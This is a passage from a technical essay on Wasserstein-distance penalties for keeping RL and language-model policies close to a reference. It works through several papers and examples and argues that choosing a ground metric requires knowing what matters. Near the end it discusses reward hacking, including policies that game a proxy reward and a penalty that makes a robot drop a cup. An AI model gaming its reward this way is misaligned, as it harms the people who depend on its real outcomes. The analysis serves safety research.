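Here $L$ limits how fast the flow's velocity can change from one point to the next. They point out that every standard network has some finite $L$, so the inequality always holds. But it weakens quickly as $L$ grows, because the factor $e^{2L}$ is about 7 if $L$ is 1 and about 400 if $L$ is 3. To state a distance limit, a designer would have to know $L$, and if $L$ is large, even a small penalty would guarantee little.

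The complete method was best or within 5% of the best in seven of nine groups of tasks, and trained five to 14 times as fast as other methods that learn a distribution of returns. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues changed only the penalty, and flow anchoring was best or nearly so in four of five tasks. However, both alternatives also penalised squared Euclidean differences between actions, so even this test does not show which ground metric is best.

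When the robots continued learning by trial and error after the offline phase, Lee and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight to let them explore more widely. This makes sense if the penalty is meant to compensate for missing data, but a penalty meant to prevent harm would be most needed when the robot starts to try things that are not in the data.

### A small change on the brake pedal

For simulated robots, Euclidean distance between actions is a sensible default because a small change in a motor's push usually produces a small change in movement, at least over a short time. The distance also requires no information beyond the actions themselves, and its gradient is easy to compute during training.

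This metric has two weaknesses that matter for harm: it ignores the state, and it treats changes in opposite directions alike. Suppose a car's braking force runs from 0 to 1, and the reference policy brakes at 0.8 when a pedestrian steps into the road. A policy that brakes at 0.7 is at distance 0.1 and may not stop in time. A policy that brakes at 1.0 is at distance 0.2 and stops early, yet the first policy incurs the smaller penalty. On an empty road neither change would matter much, but each would incur the same penalty as it does in front of the pedestrian.

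A designer could make distances larger wherever braking is important, or make a shift toward less braking count for more than an equal shift toward more braking. The second change would break the rule that a metric is the same in both directions. Either change would require knowing what happens when a car brakes too little and how bad that is.

### Features of a trajectory

What an action does often becomes clear only later, which is a reason to compare whole trajectories instead. Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*, believed theirs was the first method to add a Wasserstein term between trajectory distributions to reinforcement learning. A trajectory is a long record of states, actions and rewards, and there is no obvious distance between two such records. Their algorithm therefore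 takes a function $f$ as one of its inputs. The function turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a point in some space that has a metric $d$, and the ground distance between two trajectories is

$$d\big(f(\tau_1),f(\tau_2)\big).$$

Whoever supplies $f$ decides which features of behaviour count. Abdullah and colleagues claim an advantage over KL and total variation only for cases where someone can define a relevant geometry.

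They tried two such functions. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a hilly 7-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and the penalty for each step increased with the height of the cell it led to. The function $f$ recorded the share of time the agent spent in each cell. The reference was the single best route, and the algorithm rewarded the agent for staying close to it. Over 12,000 attempts, the agent often found a nearly optimal route, but without the Wasserstein term it often didn't. Since the reference was already the right answer, the experiment shows that the method can pull a policy towards a target, but doesn't test whether closeness in this metric is worth having when the reference is merely acceptable.

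The shares of time show where the agent went but not in what order. A robot that brings a box from the store room to the office can spend the same time in each cell as a robot that takes the box from the office to the store room. The distance between their trajectories is zero, although the robots do opposite things. This $d$ therefore breaks the first condition for a metric on trajectories, that only identical outcomes are at distance zero. A policy can switch between any two trajectories that $f$ maps to the same point without adding to the Wasserstein distance.

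In the other experiment, Abdullah and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty to push two policies apart, aiming to learn two different good policies at once. An agent moved on a plane with two goals, and its reward depended on its distance to the nearer one. $f$ recorded only the agent's horizontal position. After about 100 rounds of training, the two policies had clearly separated. This works if the goals lie side by side. If one had been directly above the other, the reversed penalty would not have pushed the policies toward different goals.

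One of their motivating examples is a telecommunications network whose operator wants several good control policies, so that one can take over if equipment fails. Two policies should count as different if they rely on different links, nodes or frequencies. These features are a good choice because they follow from the operator's aim of surviving the loss of a link. If the operator wanted, for example, to give every customer a fair share of capacity instead, it would need different features.

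A designer who chooses $f$ without a purpose in mind can easily leave out what matters. If a cleaning robot takes the reference policy's usual path but knocks over a vase on the way, it still spends the same share of time in each cell, so the distance is zero. The designer could add the vase's state to $f$, but would have to think of the vase first.

### Words compared by their embeddings

A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and tokens used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. Na and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between embeddings as the ground metric in their method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization. They take the embeddings from the reference model and keep them fixed during training.

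The model receives a penalty for each token it produces. Suppose the reference model always answers "cat", and "kitten" is 0.3 and "table" 1.2 away from it. If the trained model answers "cat" 60%, "kitten" 30% and "table" 10% of the time, the only possible transport plan moves the probability of "kitten" and "table" back to "cat", and $W_1$ is $0.3\times0.3+0.1\times1.2=0.21$. This equals the average penalty when each "cat" is penalized by 0, each "kitten" by 0.3 and each "table" by 1.2. KL would give "kitten" and "table" an infinite penalty because the reference model never produces them.

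When the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens, the prices are harder to see but have the same meaning. They are the dual variables of the transport problem, and each one says how fast the distance would grow if the model gave that token a little more probability. Only differences between prices matter, so one can add the same constant to all of them. With Sinkhorn's algorithm, the price of token $x$ is

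$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log u(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is the token's row factor. Na and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, which contradicts their own definition of the factors and would reward distance. Their code probably had the sign right, because the penalties they measured rise with the KL penalty.

In the "cat" example, the formula gives the ground distance plus $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log P(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the trained model's probability for the token. At the paper's setting of $\lambda=100$, this term changes the three values by less than 0.03. Computing these values lengthens training by only 2.5%.

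### Everything beyond the 512 nearest tokens

The full table of distances between tokens is too large to store, so Na and colleagues keep only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treat all others as infinite. They mostly use Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, so more than 99% of pairs are infinitely far apart.

If "table" is not among the neighbours of "cat", no finite plan can move probability from one to the other, and the Wasserstein distance becomes infinite as soon as the model gives "table" any probability. KL is likewise infinite when the model gives probability to an outcome the reference policy never produces. In practice the penalty stays finite because the code adds small constants for numerical stability and stops after a set number of rounds. For distant tokens, the size of the penalty presumably depends more on those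 details than on the embeddings.

A second shortcut affects rare tokens. For each partial answer, the method keeps only each model's 128 most probable tokens and the token actually produced, and pools the remaining probability in one dummy token. Improbable continuations therefore lose their individual distances, even though a serious error may well be among them.

Both numbers are compromises between memory, time and performance, but they also determine which replacements carry a moderate penalty and which are practically forbidden. Words close to the reference model's choice are penalized only slightly, while words from a different topic are effectively ruled out. This helps keep a policy conservative only if harmful replacements are usually far from what the reference model would have written.

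### Win rates against KL

Na and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset for summarising Reddit posts, and HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset. For each comparison, they drew five samples of 50 prompts and had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers to each prompt. They tuned the weight $\beta$ separately for each penalty. The table shows how often the Wasserstein model beat the model with a KL penalty.

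| Setting | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|
| Summaries, Gemma-2B | 0.608 |
| Dialogue, Gemma-2B | 0.616 |
| Summaries, cosine instead of Euclidean distance | 0.644 |
| Summaries, 256 instead of 512 neighbours | 0.572 |
| Summaries, embeddings from Gemma-7B | 0.556 |
| Summaries, 5 instead of 10 Sinkhorn rounds | 0.328 |
| Summaries, Gemma-7B for both models | 0.532 |
| Dialogue, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat for both models | 0.560 |

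The advantage over KL is real but moderate, and it is smaller for the larger Gemma model. If the 0.532 also comes from 250 comparisons, it is within about one standard error of an even result. Some of the advantage does not require a ground metric. Chi-squared divergence beat KL on summaries with a win rate of 0.540, and KL with the two distributions swapped beat the usual KL on dialogue at 0.564.

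Na and colleagues conclude from the result for cosine distance that the method is robust to the choice of metric. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two embeddings instead of the gap between their end points. But if all embeddings have the same length $\ell$,

$$\|x-y\|^2=2\ell^2(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $y$. Both distances then put the neighbours of every token in the same order. Real embeddings differ in length, so the two orders will not match perfectly, but the test compares two ways of reading the same embeddings. It supports robustness to that change and no more. A metric from another source, such as people's ratings of how much a change of word matters, could give quite different results.

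Using embeddings from a larger model of the same family changes the metric somewhat more, and it lowered Gemma-2B's win rate from 0.608 to 0.556. Na and colleagues suspect that a model learns best with the geometry of its own embeddings. If so, the best metric for training reflects how the model already represents words, which may differ from how much a change of word matters to the reader.

They also checked whether the penalty reflects meaning by comparing it with BERTScore, which measures similarity using another language model's embeddings, on answers from the trained and reference models. Closeness under the Wasserstein penalty had a correlation with BERTScore of 0.216 on summaries and 0.175 on dialogue, compared with 0.173 and 0.017 for KL. The Wasserstein penalty did better on both datasets, but even a correlation of 0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in BERTScore. During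 training on summaries, the Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917, so they were mostly large for the same changes.

### Opposites and negations

Words can be used in similar ways and still differ in meaning. A model learns its embeddings by predicting text, and opposites often fit the same contexts. Either "increase" or "decrease" could complete "The doctor told her to … the dose". Many opposites are therefore likely to lie close together, some of them closer than two words with the same meaning but different styles. Na and colleagues don't report where opposites lie in the embeddings they used, so it is unclear how far this is true of Gemma. Their comparison with BERTScore can't settle the question, because it averages over whole answers and relies on embeddings that may have the same weakness.

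If opposites do lie close together, the method penalizes reversals of meaning only lightly. Suppose the reference model answers "decrease", with "increase" at a distance of 0.4 and "lower" at 0.5. Reversing the advice then carries a smaller penalty than rephrasing it. The same error occurred in the cup example, where measuring in centimetres put the broken cup closer to the shelf than the cup on the counter.

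KL would not rank the reversal above the rephrasing either, but it depends on how improbable each word is under the reference model. If the reference model gives both "increase" and "lower" a probability of one in a million, a model that is almost certain to write one of them incurs a penalty of about $\log 10^6\approx 13.8$, whichever word it is. If "lower" has a probability of 10% instead, its penalty is only about 2.3. KL therefore penalizes the reversal heavily when the reference model reliably gives the right advice, without using the words' meanings. The Wasserstein penalty for "increase" stays near 0.4 however improbable the word is under the reference model, as long as that model would normally write "decrease".

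The method also penalizes the reversal only once, because it compares the two models' next tokens after the same partial answer. After the trained model has written "increase the dose to", the reference model may well continue the same way, in which case the remaining words add little to the total penalty. KL penalties share this property, but they can be far larger for the decisive word.

Negation is even harder to handle with a metric on single tokens. If the reference model writes "do not take this with alcohol" and the trained model leaves out "not", the change appears as probability moving from "not" to "take". That move is weighted by the distance between the embeddings of the two words, which has no particular connection to the difference between a warning and an invitation. To give that difference a large weight, a designer would need distances between whole sentences that depend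 on what readers would do after reading them.

### Returns, success rates and win rates

The robot experiments measure returns and success rates, and the language experiments mostly measure which answer GPT-4 prefers. GPT-4 judged summaries on relevance, coherence, fluency and agreement with the original post. The dialogue dataset contains people's preferences for answers that are both helpful and harmless, but GPT-4 judged only which answer was more helpful. Na and colleagues also tested the method on programming problems, where it produced a correct solution at the first attempt 8.79% of the time, compared with 8.32% for KL.

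These measures are reasonable for methods meant to improve performance, but a metric can do well on them and still be bad at preventing harm. The robot tasks use the same reward to train and evaluate the policy, so the penalty can do well without protecting anything the reward leaves out.

A test of harm prevention would need a second measure not used in training, such as total commute time in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator. It would also need to compare several ground metrics with the rest of the method fixed. None of the experiments above meets both requirements.

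Average quality scores can easily miss rare failures. If a ground metric that places opposites close together led a model to reverse its advice in 1% of answers, and GPT-4 chose the other answer every time, the win rate would fall by at most one percentage point. That is less than the margins of error Na and colleagues give for their two main results, which are 2.9 and 3.9 points.

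## Which utility functions a Wasserstein limit protects

A limit on the Wasserstein distance bounds how much harm a policy can do, even if nobody has written down a utility function. The bound's usefulness depends on how fast utility changes with ground distance.

Suppose the cup in the kitchen is handmade and its owner measures losses in minutes of work. The loss is zero if the cup is on the shelf, 1 minute if it is on the counter, because somebody has to put it back, and 600 minutes if it is broken, because somebody has to make another. Utility is minus the loss. The designer measures distance in centimetres and wants to keep the expected loss to at most 6 minutes. To find the right limit, the designer needs a theorem about Wasserstein distances.

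### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

A function $f$ that gives each outcome a number is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two outcomes differ by at most their ground distance, so that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le d(x,y)$. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem states that $W_1$ is the largest difference in expected value over all such functions:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[f]\big).$$

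This is the form of $W_1$ that Arjovsky and colleagues used to train their critic. One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Take any transport plan $T$ and any 1-Lipschitz $f$. The plan uses up $\mu$ and produces $\nu$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[f]=\sum_{x,y}T(x,y)\,\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)\le\sum_{x,y}T(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

The inequality holds for every plan, including the cheapest, so no 1-Lipschitz function can show a difference larger than $W_1$.

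The other half says that some function reaches $W_1$. With finitely many outcomes, this follows from a general fact about linear programs: each has a partner problem, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual of the transport problem is to choose numbers $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ that make $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]+\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[g]$ as large as possible while $f(x)+g(y)\le d(x,y)$ for every pair. Given the best choice, define

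$$h(x)=\min_y\big(d(x,y)-g(y)\big).$$

The triangle inequality makes $h$ 1-Lipschitz. The constraint gives $h\ge f$, and since every outcome is at distance zero from itself, $h\le -g$. Therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[h]$ is at least the optimal value of the dual, which is $W_1$.

In the kitchen example, the distance between policy P, which puts the cup on the counter in 10% of cases, and policy Q, which breaks it in 10% of cases, was 10.8 cm. One utility function whose expected values under the two policies differ by this amount assigns 107.7 to the counter, 20 to the shelf and 0 to the broken cup. The shelf has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels out and leaves a difference of $0.1\times107.7\approx10.8$.

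Kantorovich proved the theorem for compact spaces in a 1942 paper, according to *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023). Later authors extended it to all separable metric spaces, according to *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021). The lists of numbers that describe a robot's position or motor commands form such spaces.

### The guarantee

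A utility function $u$ is $L$-Lipschitz if $|u(x)-u(y)|\le L\,d(x,y)$ for every pair of outcomes. Dividing it by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz function, so the theorem applies. If $\delta$ is the distance limit, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]\;\le\;L\,W_1(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;L\,\delta,$$

where $W_1$ compares the outcomes of the two policies. Expected utility can fall by at most $L$ times the limit.

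The inequality is a standard tool in robust optimisation, where planners prepare for the worst distribution near the one they estimated. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026), for example, uses it to bound the worst expected value over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. There the limit reflects uncertainty about the world, whereas here the designer imposes it on the policy.

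The guarantee covers every $L$-Lipschitz utility function, so the designer does not have to know which one is right. This is the strongest argument for conservatism with a Wasserstein distance. But the designer still has to know $L$, the largest difference in utility per unit of ground distance.

### The cup in centimetres

With three outcomes there are three pairs to check.

| Pair | Distance (cm) | Difference in loss (minutes) | Minutes per cm |
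|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf and counter | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Shelf and broken | 40 | 600 | 15 |
| Counter and broken | 107.7 | 599 | 5.6 |

The largest ratio, $L$, is 15 minutes per centimetre. To keep the expected loss to at most 6 minutes, the designer has to set the limit at $6/15=0.4$ cm.

The robot can then break the cup in 1% of cases, since $0.01\times40=0.4$. The expected loss is $0.01\times600=6$ minutes, exactly what the guarantee allows. But the robot can put the cup on the counter in only 0.4% of cases, although the owner would lose just one minute if it did so every time. If the designer loosens the limit to 10 cm so that the robot can use the counter in 10% of cases, it can also break the cup in 25% of cases, for an expected loss of 150 minutes.

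The guarantee holds, but it is restrictive, because the pair with the highest loss per centimetre determines $L$ and the resulting limit applies to every other change as well. A metric that put the broken cup further away would make the limit less restrictive.

The guarantee also applies to the average loss over all cases, and losses in the worst cases can rise much more. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) extends the bound to the average loss in the worst share $\beta$ of cases, which can rise by up to $L\delta/\beta$. With the 0.4 cm limit, the rise can reach 60 minutes for the worst 10% of cases and 600 minutes for the worst 1%, which means a broken cup in every one of that 1%.

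### The converse

The bound fails for any utility function that changes faster than the metric permits. Suppose $u(x)-u(y)>d(x,y)$ for two outcomes $x$ and $y$, and the reference policy sometimes produces $x$. Let a new policy produce $y$ instead of $x$ with probability $q$ and change nothing else. One valid plan moves $q$ from $x$ to $y$, so $W_1$ is at most $q\,d(x,y)$. Expected utility falls by

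$$q\,\big(u(x)-u(y)\big)>q\,d(x,y)\ge W_1.$$

The loss is larger than the distance, so the bound with $L=1$ fails. Together with the guarantee, this means that that bound holds for all pairs of distributions if and only if $u$ is 1-Lipschitz. The designer's choice of metric therefore determines which utility functions a given limit protects.

With finitely many outcomes at positive distances from each other, every utility function has some finite $L$, and the metric only determines how large it is. But if two outcomes are at distance zero, a utility function that assigns them different values has no finite $L$, so no limit protects it. Abdullah and colleagues' measure of time spent in each cell has this problem because it puts some robots that do opposite things at distance zero.

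For a single known reference policy, the condition only has to hold for moves that start from an outcome the policy produces and that lower utility. The reference policy in the kitchen always leaves the cup on the shelf, so the distance between the counter and the broken pieces does not matter. This spares the designer many comparisons, but they still have to compare the reference policy's outcomes with every harmful outcome the new policy could reach.

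Ok and Weaver show what the Lipschitz condition means for people's choices between lotteries. Suppose the owner prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$. Now replace a share $\lambda$ of $p$ with another lottery $p'$, and the same share of $q$ with $q'$. Their condition is that the preference survives whenever

$$\lambda<\frac{K}{K+W_1(p',q')},$$

where $K$ is a positive number that may depend on $p$ and $q$ but not on $p'$ and $q'$. They prove that someone who can rank all lotteries, and whose ranking of two lotteries never changes when both are mixed with the same third one, meets this condition exactly when their utility function is Lipschitz.

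For example, suppose the owner prefers a cup on the shelf to one on the counter by one minute. The first option puts the cup on the shelf, with a small risk of breaking it. The second puts it on the counter, with the same small chance that it ends up on the shelf instead. The owner switches to the second option once that probability passes 1 in 601. The formula gives the same threshold with $K=1/15$ cm. One could in principle estimate $L$ from such choices, but they would have to include the catastrophes.

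### How much probability can reach a catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe is at least a distance $D$ from everything the reference policy produces. Any plan has to move the catastrophe's whole probability at least that far, so

$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe})\le\frac{\delta}{D}.$$

If the limit applies to $W_p$ instead of $W_1$, the bound is $(\delta/D)^p$. The table gives the highest probability that a limit of 0.4 cm allows.

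| Distance to the catastrophe | Limit on $W_1$ | Limit on $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 km | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

However, a higher $p$ does not help against a catastrophe that the metric places closer than the limit, because the limit allows such an outcome to have a probability of one for any $p$.

Suppose the shelf also holds a bottle of oil, and dropping it on the lit stove 40 cm below starts a fire that costs 6 million minutes of work. Measured in centimetres, the fire is as close as the broken cup. With the 0.4 cm limit on $W_1$, the robot could start a fire in 1% of cases, for an expected loss of 60,000 minutes. To reduce that loss to 6 minutes, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.00004 cm, and the robot could then put something on the counter only about once in 2.5 million runs.

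The designer could instead keep the limit and change the metric to put the fire 4 km away, since 6,000,000 minutes divided by 400,000 cm is again 15 minutes per centimetre. A limit caps the expected loss from every catastrophe at the same level only if each catastrophe's distance is proportional to its loss.

### Integral probability metrics

$W_1$ belongs to a family of distances that one defines by choosing a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$:

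$$\gamma_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[f]\big|.$$

These are the integral probability metrics. Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition*, credit the name to a 1997 paper by Müller and note that Zolotarev studied them earlier under another name. If a utility function is in $\mathcal{F}$, then by definition, limiting the distance to $\delta$ limits the loss of expected utility to at most $\delta$.

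The distance may protect more functions than the designer put into $\mathcal{F}$. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) uses the term "maximal generator" for the set of all functions whose difference in expected value never exceeds the distance. Total variation can be defined using only functions that equal one on some set of outcomes and zero elsewhere, but its maximal generator contains every function whose highest and lowest values differ by at most one. The maximal generator of $W_1$ contains only the 1-Lipschitz functions, which restates the converse above.

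| Distance | Utility functions it protects with $L=1$ |
|---|---|
| $W_1$ | Change by at most one per unit of ground distance |
| Total variation | Highest and lowest values differ by at most one |
| Bounded Lipschitz metric | Change by at most one per unit of ground distance and stay between −1 and 1 |
| Kolmogorov metric (outcomes on a line) | All rises and falls along the line add up to at most one |

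The maximum mean discrepancy that Wu and colleagues tested belongs to the same family, so a designer who chooses its similarity formula also chooses which utility functions the limit protects.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) prove in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that total variation is the only f-divergence that is also an integral probability metric, apart from a trivial case. In that case, $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions, and the distance is infinite unless the two distributions are identical. A limit on this distance protects every utility function, but only by ruling out any change to the policy.

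At the other extreme, $\mathcal{F}$ contains a single utility function, and the distance is the difference in its expected value between the two policies. The policy can then change in any way that doesn't affect this function's value, but the designer has to know the function. Useful sets lie between these extremes, and a ground metric describes one of them without listing its members.

### Steering beside a cliff

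So far $W_1$ has compared final outcomes, but the offline methods for robots compare actions state by state. Turning a limit on actions into a limit on harm requires knowing how much each action matters in the long run. The usual measure is the Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which Levine and colleagues define as the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on.

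Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, prove a guarantee of this kind. They study policies that imitate an expert, who here takes the place of the reference policy. If $J$ is a policy's expected total reward and $L_Q$ is the Lipschitz constant of the new policy's Q-function, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J(\pi)\le\frac{L_Q}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{ref}}\Big[W_1\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

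The average is over the states the reference policy visits. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, which accounts for small differences that recur at every step. The bound applies to human values only if the reward is the true one.

The guarantee gives no finite bound if $L_Q$ is infinite. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second with its right wheels 50 cm from the edge of a cliff, and its policy chooses a heading once a second. The reference policy drives straight ahead. A heading 1.4 degrees to the right takes the car 49 cm sideways in one second, so it stays on the road. A heading of 1.5 degrees takes it 52 cm, over the edge. At some threshold between these headings, long-run value drops by the full loss from the crash. Two headings on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite $L_Q$ exists. On a wide plain, the same two headings would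 have nearly the same value.

Averaging the distance over states makes the problem worse. A limit of 0.1 degrees on the average lets the policy match the reference exactly in 14 of 15 states and turn 1.5 degrees to the right in the fifteenth, which may be the state where the car is beside the cliff. Applying the limit in every state would prevent this, but it would still let the car always head 0.1 degrees to the right, drifting 3.5 cm a second and leaving the road after about 14 seconds.

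### Small differences that grow

Long-run value can fail to be Lipschitz even without a sudden drop in reward. According to Maran and colleagues, the known result requires

$$\gamma\,L_p\,(1+L_\pi)<1,$$

where $L_p$ limits how far apart the next states can be per unit of difference between the current states and actions, and $L_\pi$ limits how fast the policy's actions change with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the product $L_p(1+L_\pi)$ has to stay below about 1.01, so small differences can hardly grow at all from one step to the next. Maran and colleagues call this condition "very demanding and often unrealistic".

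They show what happens without it in a system whose state is a number between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies the state by 1.15 until it reaches one of the ends, and the reward equals the state. With $\gamma=0.75$, long-run value changes by at most about 7.27 per unit of state. With $\gamma=0.9$, differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and the slope of long-run value at zero is infinite. States just above and just below zero end up at 1 and −1 respectively, however close together they start. Maran and colleagues adapt this example to prove that for any constant $C$, there can be two policies whose returns differ by at least $C$ times their average action distance, even though rewards, transitions and policies are all Lipschitz.

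A weaker bound still holds, with the distance raised to a power $\alpha$ below one. In the example, the paper's formula requires $\alpha$ to be less than about 0.75 (the printed value is 0.72), so cutting the distance by a factor of 100 tightens the bound by a factor of at most about 32.

Adding random noise to the actions of both policies restores the stronger form. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the guarantee uses the largest absolute value of the Q-function divided by $\sigma$ in place of $L_Q$. The noise smooths the sudden drop because the probability of going over the edge changes gradually with the intended heading. In tests with three simulated tasks and three training algorithms, noise did little damage to the expert's performance in at least seven of nine cases. Beside a cliff, however, the guarantee compares the new policy with a noisy reference policy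 that may itself leave the road.

### Limits on states

A designer can avoid the Q-function by comparing occupancy measures instead of the actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues write a policy's return, scaled by $1-\gamma$, as the expected reward under its occupancy measure. The guarantee then applies directly, and $L$ only has to limit how fast the true reward at a single step changes with the state and action. The car's drift now increases the distance, because its positions move away from the reference policy's.

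But the designer now needs a ground metric on states. If that metric is distance in metres, driving a car off a 100-metre cliff moves it about as far as parking it 100 metres further along the road. With a limit on states, the designer no longer needs to know how actions lead to states, but still has to know how bad the states are.

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments support the move from actions to states, although they used KL and chi-squared divergence instead of a Wasserstein distance. In the diabetes simulator, the reference policy's true reward was −72,600. The best policy with a penalty on actions did slightly worse, at −73,400, while the best with a penalty on occupancy measures reached −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic simulator the gap was small, with −1,290 for the action penalty and −1,150 for the occupancy penalty. Laidlaw and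 colleagues chose the best weight for each penalty using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do, so these figures are what each penalty can achieve when its weight is well chosen. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

Penalties on occupancy measures can discourage real improvements along with reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small grid worlds: a safe reference policy, one that hacks the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. For each of ten training runs per grid world, it checks whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. In many cases no weight does, because one high enough to make the hack unattractive also makes the real improvement unattractive.

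This must happen whenever the hack earns more proxy reward than the real improvement and is no further from the reference policy. Measured in centimetres, the broken cup is closer to the shelf than the cup on the counter is, so if dropping the cup earned even slightly more proxy reward than moving it to the counter, no penalty weight would make the robot prefer to move it.

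## The argument that choosing a metric requires knowing what matters

A designer can make a distance limit less restrictive by placing the broken cup further away in the metric, but only someone who knows that a broken cup is worse than a moved one would think of doing so. This suggests a general argument against Wasserstein distances as a way of avoiding questions about values:

1. The purpose of conservatism is to limit harm without value knowledge.
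2. A limit on the Wasserstein distance serves this purpose only if the ground metric places harmful changes far from what the reference policy does.
3. No fact that is free of value knowledge picks out such a metric.
4. Therefore, whoever picks such a metric uses value knowledge.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 only if the designer picks the metric for a good reason. A designer could also pick a suitable metric by luck. If someone measured changes by how much noise they make, a broken cup would count as far from an intact cup on the shelf, and the limit would protect the cup. But a gas leak from the stove would count as a small change because it makes almost no noise, and the designer would have had no reason to trust the metric to prevent one.

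The conclusion follows without premise 1, but premise 1 explains why it matters. A method that requires knowledge of values lacks the advantage that made conservatism attractive.

### Some value knowledge, or all of it

The argument's weak conclusion is that the designer needs some knowledge of what matters. Its strong conclusion is that the designer needs to know enough to write a utility function that a system could safely maximise, which is the knowledge that conservatism was meant to avoid needing.

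The four steps support only the weak conclusion. A parent who locks away the bleach before a babysitter arrives uses value knowledge, since poisoning is far worse than an inconvenient cupboard, but may have no idea how the child should best spend the evening. The strong conclusion requires the further premise that picking a metric that makes the limit both safe and useful takes as much value knowledge as writing a utility function that is safe to maximise.

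A reader can accept the four steps but reject this premise. For example, the guarantee for Lipschitz utility functions requires only an upper bound on how fast utility changes. However, finding that bound may require thinking of every catastrophe.

### Less value knowledge instead of none

Premise 1 may be too strict a requirement for conservatism. Designers already use knowledge of values when they judge that a reference policy is acceptable, and in RLHF they train the reward model on people's preferences. They may only hope to need less of this knowledge than a full utility function requires.

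Matthew Barnett's *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* (2019) shows how much such aims can differ for impact measures, which penalize an AI system according to how much it changes the world. One use is to restrain a system whose utility function roughly matches what people value but may contain mistakes. The designer of that system already knows a lot about what people value and wants protection against errors in that knowledge. Another use is to limit a system that has a narrow task and no need to change the world on a large scale. Its designer might know much less about values, but also needs the system to do far less.

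If the aim is only to reduce how much a designer must know about what matters, the weak conclusion is not a problem. A designer who has to know that fires are worse than broken cups can still avoid most of the work of writing a utility function. The strong conclusion would be a problem even for this aim, because it implies that the designer avoids none of that work.

### A poor metric with a tight limit

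Premise 2 is false if taken literally. Measured in centimetres, the broken cup is closer to the shelf than the counter is, yet a limit of 0.4 cm kept the expected loss to 6 minutes. If the metric puts every harmful outcome at a positive distance, a tight enough limit protects against any finite list of harms. At a limit of zero, the robot copies the reference policy exactly, so the designer only has to know that this policy is acceptable.

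A tight limit leaves the robot able to do little that is new. The designer also has to know how tight to make it, since the 0.4 cm that suited the cup was far too loose for the bottle of oil above the stove. So a designer with a poor metric still needs to know what matters, in order to set the limit.

A more careful version of premise 2 concerns limits that leave room for useful changes. Suppose the designer wants the robot to be free to use the counter every time. The limit then has to be at least the distance from the shelf to the counter, $d_{\text{counter}}$, and the robot can break the cup with a probability of up to $d_{\text{counter}}/d_{\text{broken}}$. If a broken cup costs $\ell$ minutes and the expected loss from breakages must stay below $\varepsilon$ minutes, the metric has to satisfy

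$$\frac{d_{\text{broken}}}{d_{\text{counter}}}\ge\frac{\ell}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the loss is 600 minutes and the maximum is 6, the broken cup has to be 100 times as far away as the counter, at 100 metres instead of 40 centimetres. This condition depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so no choice of limit can replace it.

A penalty based on a poor metric can also make a robot do more harm than it would with no penalty. Suppose the proxy reward is 10 for putting the cup on the counter, 8 for dropping it and 0 for leaving it on the shelf. With a penalty of $\beta$ per centimetre, the three actions score $10-100\beta$, $8-40\beta$ and 0.

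| Weight $\beta$ | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.033 | Puts the cup on the counter |
| Between 0.033 and 0.2 | Drops the cup |
| Above 0.2 | Leaves the cup on the shelf |

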